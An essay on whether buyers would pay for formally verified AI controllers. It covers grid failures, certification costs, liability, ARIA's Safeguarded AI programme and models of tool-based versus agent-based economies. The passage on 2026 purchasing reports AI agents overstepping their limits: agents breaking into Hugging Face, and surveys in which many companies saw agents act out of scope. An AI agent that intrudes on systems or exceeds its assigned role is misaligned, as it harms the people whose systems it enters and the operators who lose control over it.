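Verified software can still fail when the assumptions behind its proof are wrong. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, not in the verified protocols. Yang's team found a similar fault in the CompCert compiler, whose model of one processor left out a limit on the size of certain numbers. CompCert's developers had assumed that another program would catch the problem.

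Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such gaps are much worse in the physical world. A proof gives certainty about symbols, so its practical value depends on how well those symbols match reality. Nobody has a description of a human body or a city comparable to a processor's manual. Even with good equations, engineers would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use them. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon, because they come more from missing knowledge and measurements than from a shortage of mathematicians.

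Power grids are a favourable case because their physics is well understood and operators already maintain detailed models, but grids still fail. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. An offshore wind farm reacted to the disturbance in a way nobody had foreseen, many small generators disconnected themselves, and within minutes the grid had lost roughly 1,900 megawatts of generation. The operator had about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and more than a million customers lost power. A safety proof for a controller would not have covered this event if the proof assumed losses of at most 1,000 megawatts.

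Proponents of verification reply that engineers can build a wider range of possibilities into the model. They could have assumed losses of up to 2,000 megawatts and proved the controller safe for all of them. This works, but the operator would have to pay for twice the reserve every day to guard against a rare event. Proponents can also point out that an unverified controller depends on assumptions about the grid too, and that writing them down at least lets other people check them. That is a strong argument for proof as engineering discipline, but the assumptions could still be false.

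Their other answer is to monitor the grid and switch to a backup controller when the model fails. Ammann's document proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together. For a slow process such as planning a supply chain, the monitor may give people days to react. On a grid, the backup has seconds to act, and it needs a safe action that works even after the main controller's assumptions have failed. Somebody also has to model that situation and pay to keep the model up to date.

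## Which buyers pay for proof

A company has a financial reason to pay these costs when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > P + C.

Here p₀ is the yearly probability that the ordinary product fails, p₁ is the same probability for the verified product, and L is what a failure costs the buyer. P is the extra price per year of the verified product, and C is the yearly value of anything the ordinary product can do that the verified one can't.

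If a verified product cuts the yearly risk of failure from 1% to 0.01%, a grid operator that would lose £50 million in a failure saves an average of £495,000 a year (0.0099 × £50 million). A marketing team that would lose £20,000, perhaps by emailing customers the wrong discount, saves an average of £198 a year, which is less than the staff time spent comparing certificates would cost.

The grid operator has only a narrow financial case for buying proof. In an earlier example, proof added £1.5 million to the price of a system. Spread over five years, that is £300,000 a year, and re-verification might add another £100,000 a year. The operator would then be £95,000 a year ahead, provided it gives up nothing else. But if it spends £50 million a year on fuel, a verified controller that burned 0.2% more would cost it an extra £100,000 a year, cancelling the gain. Giraud and colleagues' training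 method made their networks' schedules up to two percentage points less cost-effective on some grids, so lost performance could easily cost the operator more than the proof.

The value of proof also depends on how often the ordinary product fails. This table gives the smallest loss per failure at which proof pays for itself, if it cuts the yearly risk to 0.01% and the buyer loses no capability:

| Extra cost of proof per year | Ordinary product has a 1% yearly risk | Ordinary product has a 0.1% yearly risk |
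|---|---|---|
| £400,000 | £40 million | £444 million |
| £100,000 | £10 million | £111 million |
| £10,000 | £1 million | £11 million |
| £1,000 | £100,000 | £1.1 million |

Industries with a lot to lose from failures have often spent decades making them rare, which puts these industries in the right-hand column. Proof is worth most to buyers who want AI to do a new task at which ordinary AI still fails fairly often and each failure is expensive.

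A seller can also spread the cost of one proof over many customers. If 1,000 hospitals buy the same verified controller for a drug pump, a £1.5 million proof costs each of them £1,500. The maker of a grid controller can spread much less of the cost, because the world model of one grid doesn't describe another.

### Why buyers may pay too little

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Used-car sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse. Buyers then offer even less, and in the extreme case nobody sells a good car.

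The same could happen to AI controllers. If only half of the products advertised as safe have a 0.01% risk, and the rest have a 1% risk, a safety claim is worth £247,500 a year to the grid operator. Honest sellers who spend £400,000 a year on proof can't recover the money, so they stop proving their products safe. Even if four out of five claims were true, the operator would pay at most £396,000 a year, which still wouldn't cover the cost of proof.

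Companies seem to find AI products hard to judge. In an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

A proof certificate should help buyers, because they can run the checker instead of trusting the seller. But the seller of a bad controller can prove something easy, such as that the controller never orders a power station to exceed its rated output, and advertise the product as mathematically proven. To tell a bad controller from a good one, the buyer has to understand the specification and the world model. A large grid operator employs people who can do this, but a small factory may not.

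Buyers also have little reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. If a blackout does £50 million of damage and the operator bears a fifth of it, the same proof is worth only £99,000 a year to the operator. After the British blackout of August 2019, two generating companies and a distribution business paid a total of £10.5 million into a fund run by the energy regulator, while the system operator paid no penalty.

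Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect more and more companies to find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody has checked, while the public bears part of the risk. In their model, computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, but checking the results takes human time, which stays scarce. They recommend making companies liable for rare, very large losses and treating the means of verification as a public good.

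Their argument is theoretical, and they mostly use "verification" to mean a person's judgement that the work is sound. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same errors. A small proof checker largely avoids this problem, so verified tools could get around the shortage of human checkers wherever someone can write a good specification once and reuse it many times.

### Industries where regulators demand evidence

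Regulators can deal with both problems by keeping a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. For aircraft software, the usual standard is DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as one way to meet legal requirements. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that engineers first rate how serious a failure would be, from "catastrophic" to "no effect" on safety. This rating places the software at one of five levels, A to E, and the level determines the objectives it must meet for requirements, design, coding and testing. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none.

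Synopsys, a company that sells software-testing tools, puts the typical cost of certification at $25 to $100 per line of code, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. It says auditors' scrutiny can double this for the most critical code. An airline can't avoid the expense by fitting a cheaper, uncertified autopilot, because it couldn't then legally fly the aircraft.

Most of the evidence this market pays for is tests and reviews. The DO-333 supplement lets developers use formal proof for some objectives, and Airbus had already replaced some tests with proofs when it built the A380. Proof has to compete with testing on cost, so a manufacturer will choose it where it removes enough testing to pay for itself. The seL4 team's figure of just under $400 per line is above Synopsys's range, although it also covers writing the code, and kernels are unusually difficult to write.

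Certification, like a proof, can fail if the specification is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing had judged that an unwanted activation would be less than catastrophic and let the software rely on one sensor at a time. Two crashes after false sensor readings killed 346 people, and a proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have prevented them.

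Railways come closer to being a market for proof. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which runs without drivers, opened in 1998 after the developers of its signalling software had proved the safety-critical part. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported a year later that the work took about 27,800 proofs and produced 86,000 lines of code. Proof replaced unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program separately. Neither the later tests nor the first months of service revealed a bug in the proved code.

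The buyer in Paris was RATP, a public operator with its own signalling experts, so it could judge a specification. Signalling must be approved before it goes into service, but the law didn't force RATP to choose proof. EN 50128, the European railway software standard that a successor began to replace in 2023, "highly recommends" formal methods at its two most demanding levels but lets developers use other methods if they justify them.

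The US Food and Drug Administration clears most medical AI devices by comparing them with a device already on the market. In a 2010 survey by Josh Makower and colleagues, American device companies put the average cost of bringing a device cleared this way to market at $31 million, including $24 million for work related to the regulator. The companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive, but even if the true cost were a fraction of that, buyers in a closed market would still end up paying a lot for assurance, almost none of which is machine-checked proof.

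In all three industries, regulators already keep out general agents that can't be shown to be safe. A verified signalling system therefore takes business from other approved signalling systems and does little to reduce demand for agents.

### What AI law, liability and insurance require

The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious candidate for a similar rule covering AI in general. It classes some uses as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Once the rules for these uses take effect, developers will have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. For electricity, developers can assess their own compliance without an outside inspector.

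The Act doesn't require a machine-checkable proof. A developer could comply with test results and well-kept records, which should cost far less. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates may well be too low, but even ten times as much would be a small fraction of the £1.5 million that proof added in the example.

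Strict liability gives developers a more direct reason to prevent failures. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies it to software sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal files. A factory owner who loses a week's production has to rely on the contract, and software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees paid over the past year. If a controller costs £100,000 a year and its failure costs £50 million, that cap could leave the customer with 99.8% of the loss.

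Insurers could show buyers what a safety proof is worth by discounting their premiums. An insurer that believed a proof cut a customer's expected losses by £495,000 a year could offer a discount of nearly that much. It would need evidence that the proof reduces claims, but verified AI tools have almost no claims history. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but it assesses them by statistical testing. Since January 2026, standard American policy wordings have also allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, which leaves companies to bear more of the risk themselves.

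Some risks may be too large to insure. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic has told investors that it might be unable to get insurance for damages from a catastrophic incident. The public would benefit most from making such failures less likely, but neither insurance nor liability would fully reward a company for doing so.

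### Purchasing after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's sales reportedly rose after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. They should have suffered if the attack had put buyers off general agents. In mid-August, Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that annual revenue at the current rate had passed $40 billion. It also described a sharp rise in demand for OpenAI's agents in recent weeks. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, put the figure at nearly $70 billion, which would mean growth of about 75% in six weeks.

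The second number, $70 billion, was misleading. On 8 October, Mills (2026) corrected it to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The $70 billion came from an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own. Anthropic includes everything a customer pays through a cloud company such as Amazon, while OpenAI includes only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors had taken the August figure of $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI reported.

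The rise from $40 billion to $50 billion isn't reliable either. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* reports that investors had adjusted the August figure upwards too, in which case real growth was faster than 25%. If revenue grew by 70% over the quarter to $50 billion, it started July at about $29 billion. OpenAI's finance chief later confirmed a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September, so sales almost certainly rose after the attack.

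Sales then stopped rising. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November. Its unnamed sources mainly blame the poor reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. The September surge had followed the launch of a more popular model. Buyers seem to have responded much more to how good the models were than to what the agents did in July, though sales might have grown faster without the attack.

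Anthropic's contract data also shows heavy buying. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. But most of that year came before the July attack, and the figures don't cover what assurances those customers asked for.

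American companies' spending on AI slowed in August and September, but falling prices seem to explain this better than the attack does. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, tracks its customers' spending on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that this spending jumped 42% in July and then grew by only 1.5% over the next two months. But the number of tokens kept rising. In October the average price fell by 21% while spending rose 1.65%, which implies that companies bought about 29% more tokens. In Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices.

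There is better evidence that companies changed how they use agents. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation let some agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. Plumb reports that this share was 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers each month, with only 140 people in August, and didn't establish why the answers changed. The share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell at least as much among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the drop.

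When these buyers were asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems, and only 11% chose safety and policy evaluation. Formal proof wasn't one of the answers. Ramp's data suggests that people still supervise most AI work. Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments.

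Failures haven't stopped companies from planning to use agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly two-thirds of companies had seen an agent exceed its intended role. In *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), only a quarter of security teams were using agents for defence, but another 55% were testing or considering them. Security specialists in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) say that the attack changed how people talk about agents without reducing enthusiasm for them. Several of these specialists work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they gain from both fear of attacks and enthusiasm for agents.

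The weak reaction makes sense because the July attack hurt Hugging Face, while a company using OpenAI's agents to write software lost nothing and had no financial reason to pay more for its next agent. Buyers might react very differently to an incident that cost them millions.

### How much of the market would pay

There is no sound estimate of what share of AI spending goes to uses where buyers pay extra for proof. The closest data is in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which breaks down Ramp customers' AI spending by purpose. In October 2026, engineering made up 72% of the spending Kharazian could classify and customer support 13.3%, leaving about 15% for everything else.

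The share of the market that has a use for proof may exceed 15%. Engineering includes code for restaurant websites and code for heart monitors, and only the latter meets the buyer's condition. The 15% itself covers office work such as marketing as well as power grids and hospitals. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp observes payments by businesses in its own sample. A grid operator that buys a controller as part of a £20 million contract with an equipment maker may not appear as an AI customer.

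A proper estimate would have to sort spending by how much a failure would cost, what share of that cost the buyer would bear and how likely failure is now. It would also go out of date quickly. If AI cut the yearly cost of proof from £400,000 to £10,000, the smallest loss that would justify buying proof would fall from £40 million to £1 million, and many more companies could lose £1 million than £40 million.

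## What Britain's Safeguarded AI programme tried and changed

Hardly anyone sells verified AI tools yet, so spending data can't show whether a grid operator or a drug company would buy one. A government could find out by paying developers to build some and offering them to such buyers. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 with £59 million, is the closest thing to that experiment. Dalrymple hoped that at least one operator would be using a verified AI system in its everyday work by 2028. In the first half of 2026, ARIA cancelled the funding round meant to achieve this.

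### Three doubts and three demonstrations

Dalrymple split the programme into three parts, one for each doubt he wanted to answer. To show that people can formally specify safety in the real world, ARIA would fund software that let engineers and doctors write models and specifications without being mathematicians. Models from different fields had to work together. For example, a lockdown changes when people use electricity, so a model of an epidemic should be able to feed into a model of the power grid.

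To show that provably safe systems could compete economically, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single group to train a controller for an important, complex system and prove limits on its probability of failure. The controller had to outperform uncertified ones and cope better when things went wrong, although Dalrymple would accept results from a simulation.

The remaining doubt was whether anyone would use such a system when mainstream AI was available, and the test was to get an organisation to keep one in production. In his August 2024 call for application projects, Dalrymple reframed the doubt as the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI. This version is easier to refute, because a verified controller that saves a grid operator £1 million a year has added value even if the operator also doubles its spending on general agents.

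### How a controller would reach a customer

In the planned workflow, AI models would first help a customer's engineers turn spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers into a world model. The engineers would check the world model and agree on a specification. Dalrymple's example specification limits the probability that the controller injures anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

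Developers would then adapt a frontier model to the job, shrinking or simplifying the model until a verifier could check it. Whenever the verifier found a situation in which the controller broke the specification, developers could add that situation to the training data. After a successful proof, the customer would get the controller, its certificate and a backup controller that performs worse but stays safe in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple wanted the training group to work under tight security because he expected its methods to make AI less prone to accidents but also easier to misuse.

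### Choosing where to try it

Dalrymple looked for problems that come in many sizes, from trivial to impractical. On a power grid, these might range from one home battery to every battery in the country. Scientists had to understand the system already, so that the difficulty came from its many interacting parts. The predictions had to hold up despite small measurement errors. Applicants also had to show that their data had no systematic bias, or that they had a plan to deal with it. Full use of the technology in the field had to be worth billions of pounds.

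Two further criteria make the programme a weak test of substitution. Dalrymple wanted fields where buyers were avoiding AI because it was too unreliable, and such fields have few general agents to displace. He also wanted an existing method to compare the new system with, such as the software and staff the operator already used. A controller that cut a grid's costs by 3% would have been a success for ARIA, but nobody would have learned whether the operator had been thinking of buying an agent. Dalrymple's argument didn't depend on substitution, since his game model only requires the tools to earn money while the players hold back.

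The 2024 call left out verified software. Dalrymple explained that AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, so success there would not change their minds. He wanted proofs about physical systems.

### What the application teams did

ARIA planned to spend £5.4 million on about ten teams and funded nine, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). If it spent the whole budget, they received £600,000 each on average. In this first phase, the teams would interview customers, collect data, write simple models by hand and plan a route to deployment. Two to four teams would then share a further £8.2 million or £8.4 million (the call gives both figures) and use the programme's new tools to build a prototype and then a product.

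SAGEflex, one of the Oxford projects, dealt with the power grid. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for a control room to direct one by one. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster's team worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, grid operators don't use this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to write a graded series of test problems, build a software platform for them and connect it to ARIA's workflow. The project was due to finish in May 2026, and the page gives no measured results.

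If SAGEflex is right about the operators, proof could open a new market for AI. The verified system would either use batteries that now sit idle at busy times or replace conventional control software, so it would not take sales from general agents.

Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, also at Oxford, used a program called PRISM to assess AI for running business processes. PRISM calculates how likely different outcomes are in a mathematical model. Yoshida's group also had a project with Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials. According to Clinical Trials Arena, Lindus thinks current AI isn't reliable enough to design trials, where a mistake could have severe consequences. The University of Birmingham lists a project with the drug company AstraZeneca that runs until November 2027, well after the first phase was due to end in March 2026.

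The most detailed published account comes from HASH, a software start-up that studied supply chains for medicines. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies, and built mathematical models of common processes with researchers at Oxford.

One of HASH's proposed products would protect medicines that must stay between 2°C and 8°C in transit. Suppose a shipment has reached 6.5°C and, according to the world model, will warm by 0.3°C to 0.7°C an hour. Its destination is four hours away, and a cold store is two hours away. The shipment would reach the cold store at 7.9°C at most, but could reach its destination at 9.3°C. A verified controller would divert it to the cold store, with a proof that it stays below 8°C on the way for every rate of warming in the model.

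Other decisions are harder to specify. Ink & Switch, a software research lab, describes a surge in demand for vaccines while a factory is short of workers and there is too little refrigerated transport. Planners then have to decide which regions get the scarce supplies. HASH's specification would forbid moving medicine from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one, but somebody has to rank the patients first, which a proof cannot do.

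HASH cites an estimate that temperature failures cost the drug industry more than $35 billion a year, but it hasn't measured how much of that a controller would save. Its other figures, such as a 10% higher yield from better-controlled manufacturing, are also outside estimates, and they apply to broader kinds of technology.

None of these public descriptions includes a measured comparison between a verified controller and the system it would replace. As of mid-November 2026, there was none on ARIA's programme page either, though individual teams may have reported simulations in academic papers. The lack of a comparison is little evidence about whether the controllers would have worked, because the first phase ended before anyone was supposed to build them.

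### What the supply-chain managers wanted

The interviews are the programme's best evidence about buyers. HASH found that some companies were working towards supply chains that run with very little human help, while others used generative AI only for small jobs such as writing up meetings. In many interviews, people wanted to check and, if necessary, change an AI's decisions before they took effect, rather than automate fully in the near term.

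Many also complained that they couldn't see the reasons for an AI's recommendations. Even when a system rarely made mistakes, they often repeated its analysis by hand, so it saved them no work. A proof certificate could remove some of that checking. But it would show only that a plan meets the specification, and a planner may still want to know why the AI chose that plan over another safe one. If the planner edits the plan, the proof may no longer cover it. A gatekeeper that checks each plan separately would suit these buyers better than a controller that developers prove safe once, because it could also check the edited version.

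The biggest obstacles came from how companies operated and had little to do with proof. Companies kept their data in incompatible systems, and their suppliers were often unwilling to share data. Experienced planners followed unwritten rules. Some firms were too busy replacing their main business software to try anything else. A verified tool needs most of these problems solved first, because its world model depends on the data and the unwritten rules. HASH expects companies to bring their data together, then add monitoring, prediction and advice, and only then let the AI act.

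A general agent would be subject to the same company rules about sending data to outsiders. But it might be useful much sooner, because it could start with the spreadsheets and emails that planners already have. For a company choosing between the two, the longer wait for the narrow tool could matter as much as the price of a proof.

HASH sells software of this kind, so it has an interest in finding demand for it. It planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026 and offers pilot partners its platform for free. A successful pilot would therefore show that companies are willing to use the system, but not that they would pay for it.

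### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA ended the machine-learning track first. It had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18 million. Dalrymple described the decision in an interview that ARIA published in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, he had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the bidders, because he now expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the track immediately, and they did.

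Dalrymple's reasoning is partly good news for verified tools, because if general models can write world models and search for proofs, the tools should get cheaper without a special research programme. But the cancelled track was also supposed to produce controllers simple enough to verify, and better general models don't automatically provide those. Giraud and colleagues got useful bounds for their power-grid networks only after training the networks with verification in mind. The cancellation also left the programme without the group that was going to compare certified controllers with uncertified ones. That comparison was the programme's planned answer to the doubt about economic competitiveness.

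ARIA next dropped the second round of application projects. It said these projects were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That purpose depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA said the pace of AI progress had proved false.

According to this explanation, a drug company has to go through a gatekeeper for a powerful general model's abilities only when the public can't get the model itself. If anyone can subscribe to the model, the gatekeeper's products have to compete with it. ARIA had concluded that such products would face this competition, and it cancelled the round that might have shown how well they would compete.

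In May 2026, Ammann revised Dalrymple's thesis, moving the £18 million to the proof tools and completing the programme's shift from seeking international agreement to making society more resilient. The 2024 plan had been for agreement to follow a convincing demonstration, but ARIA didn't expect its first operational user until about 2028. The programme's leaders lost confidence in international agreement well before the demonstration that was supposed to make it more likely. They may be right that the demonstration would have come too late, but it is still unknown whether it would have persuaded governments.

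### Cybersecurity first

ARIA now prioritises the kind of verified software that the 2024 call left out. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over private wires but now often use the internet, and AI is making skilled cyberattacks available to more people. He also expected software to produce results faster than physical systems, which mattered more because he now expected AI to change society sooner.

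By mid-November 2026, ARIA was taking proposals for such work on a rolling basis. Funded teams will build security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. The attacks should test the specifications well, because attackers look for whatever the developers forgot to rule out. But they won't test whether verified tools replace general agents. An infrastructure company that buys a verified firewall will probably use it to replace an unverified one, since nobody would use a general agent to filter network traffic.

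The new programme also changes the role of general agents. Under the 2024 plan, a customer would have used a verified controller instead of open access to a frontier model. The 2026 thesis describes fleets of AI agents that write software, models and proofs, with a trusted checker to catch their mistakes. If this works, organisations will be able to trust agents with more work and may well buy more of them. The programme's design therefore treats verification and general agents as complements, though this is an assumption rather than a finding.

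Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. She has left open whether ARIA will invite more application projects in 2027, and the programme is due to end that December.

### How much the change counts against verified tools

A critic could argue that the cancelled round suggests verified tools were not close to winning customers, since ARIA had every reason to show that such tools can succeed and the round would have cost only about 14% of its budget. This argument has some force when applied to the timetable. Dalrymple's plan allowed about four years between his founding document and the first operational user, and AI companies released several generations of general models in the first two.

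It is much weaker evidence about what buyers prefer, because no team had yet offered a finished verified controller to a customer who could have bought a general agent for the same job. ARIA let the existing projects run to completion and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress, so some evidence may still come from the work with HASH's partners or AstraZeneca. To learn whether the tools replace general agents, the teams would have to ask each company what it would have bought without the tool, then compare its spending on agents with that of similar companies that never had the tool.

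## Whether buyers use narrow tools in place of general agents

A buyer who chooses a narrow tool may give up some of what a general agent would have done. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimates the size of this loss for a whole economy. He compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", where AI systems do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. He assumes that these agents are already safe, so the comparison covers only their economic benefits.

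### How the RAND model works

In Tool World, yearly output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α).

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology, and α is capital's share of output, set at 0.35. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α).

N is the number of agents, each of which does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. N depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, so a richer economy can run more agents, which make it richer. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware also supports more agents as hardware gets cheaper.

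In Sytsma's model, technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Tools make human researchers 10% to 90% more productive. An agent does research by itself and counts as one to 20 human researchers. Nobody knows the right values for most of these inputs, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing random values from wide ranges each time.

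| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World is only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In roughly 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster, because Agent World has too few agents and they aren't very productive.

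Most of the gain comes from research. Growth speeds up dramatically only in runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, and their skill at research predicts the results much better than their skill at ordinary work. The model doesn't separate industries, but these results suggest that an economy would lose far less by using controllers instead of agents on power grids than by keeping agents out of laboratories.

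### What it would cost to do without agents

Sytsma also calculated how much extra value Tool World would need, perhaps from being safer, before a government should prefer it. With future output discounted at 8% a year, a government that hardly minds risk would need 23% more value, or 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A very cautious government would need only 10%, or 1.2 times GDP, because it gives little weight to the few runs with enormous growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the extra value needed would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

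Under Sytsma's formula, the 23% implies that the least cautious government should give up agents if they have more than about a 10% chance of destroying all output from 2025 onwards. Amodei and Musk have publicly put the danger at 10% or more. For more cautious governments, the formula breaks down because it treats any chance of losing everything as infinitely bad.

Delaying agents also has an economic cost. Sytsma values having self-replicating agents one year sooner at 60% of a year's GDP in the median run. That overstates what agents contribute, since the calculation includes growth that would have happened anyway. The same method gives about 18% for an economy with no AI that grows at 1.8% a year.

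These results seem to count against Dalrymple's expectation that guaranteed systems would earn about 17% of what unconstrained AI would, but they leave out most uses of narrow tools. In Sytsma's average results for 2045, tools add only about 1% as much output as agents do, or about 6% at the median growth rates. Tools in Sytsma's Tool World raise output only by helping researchers, so a controller that saves a power station fuel adds nothing. A controller that acts without human approval doesn't fit either of Sytsma's worlds.

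The model also doesn't include companies choosing between a controller and an agent, so it can't show whether better tools would reduce demand for agents. It does estimate what agents would be worth if they were safe, which is a reason to expect strong demand for them.

### Software that agents call

General agents already use a lot of narrow software. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 functions that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for agents to call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. These functions let agents do things like read a calendar, send an email or click on web pages. Stein calls them tools, but "connectors" is clearer here because they needn't contain any AI.

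A narrow connector gives an agent access to one program or data source, while a general one lets it do things like browse the web or run any code. Narrow connectors make up 86% of those published but only 55% of downloads. Over the 16 months, the general share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and the share of connectors that let an agent change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. The exact shares are uncertain because Stein used an AI model to sort the connectors, and human experts agreed with its narrow and general labels only 72% of the time.

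Stein's data can't establish that narrow software and general agents are complements, even though a connector is useless without an agent to call it. Stein counted only tools built for agents, so a company that dropped its agent and bought a standalone controller would not appear in the data. Stein also has no figures for each company's spending on agents, so the study can't show whether a new connector led anyone to buy more agents.

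Even the use of connectors is uncertain, because download figures count installations rather than calls. A developer may download the same connector for every new virtual machine, while a company that uses a hosted version may never download it. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

If these data show any substitution, it is probably general tools replacing narrow ones, the opposite of what the claim predicts. An agent that can use a web browser can order from a supplier's website without a special connector, and general connectors are gaining share. Still, total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year, so downloads of narrow connectors also rose more than a hundredfold.

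Very little of this activity involves the industries where verified tools look most promising. Software and IT account for 90% of downloads. Logistics, heavy industry, healthcare and several other fields together make up about 1%.

### Specialised and general models in finance

Finance is a good place to compare specialised and general models because companies have tried both on the same tasks. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model called BloombergGPT from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. It did better than general models of similar size on financial tests. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) takes this as proof that specialised models are more effective in finance, but notes that seven of the 17 tests concerned sentiment, meaning whether a text is good or bad news.

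The advantage didn't extend to harder questions. Later in 2023, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions that require several steps of arithmetic with figures from company reports. It answered 76% correctly, against 43% for BloombergGPT. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) describes the same pattern in later work, where training on financial text helps a great deal with sorting and labelling but general models remain ahead on complex reasoning.

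*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) shows how quickly general models can overtake specialised ones. It tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using a score that falls when a model misses errors or reports false ones. Dianjin-R1-7B, a general model given further training in finance, scored 15.8%, which was better than the model it was built from. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40% with no special training in finance, and GPT-4o scored 48%. For this task, a company that had bought the specialised model would have done better to wait for the next general one.

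However, some evidence favours specialised models. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) reports that they often beat GPT-4 at judging sentiment, reasoning about numbers and analysing regulatory documents, and that many are free to use. *FinBERT2* (2025) argues that small models trained on more financial text can match or beat much larger ones. For a bank that has to label millions of news stories a day, a small model's lower running cost could easily determine which model it chooses.

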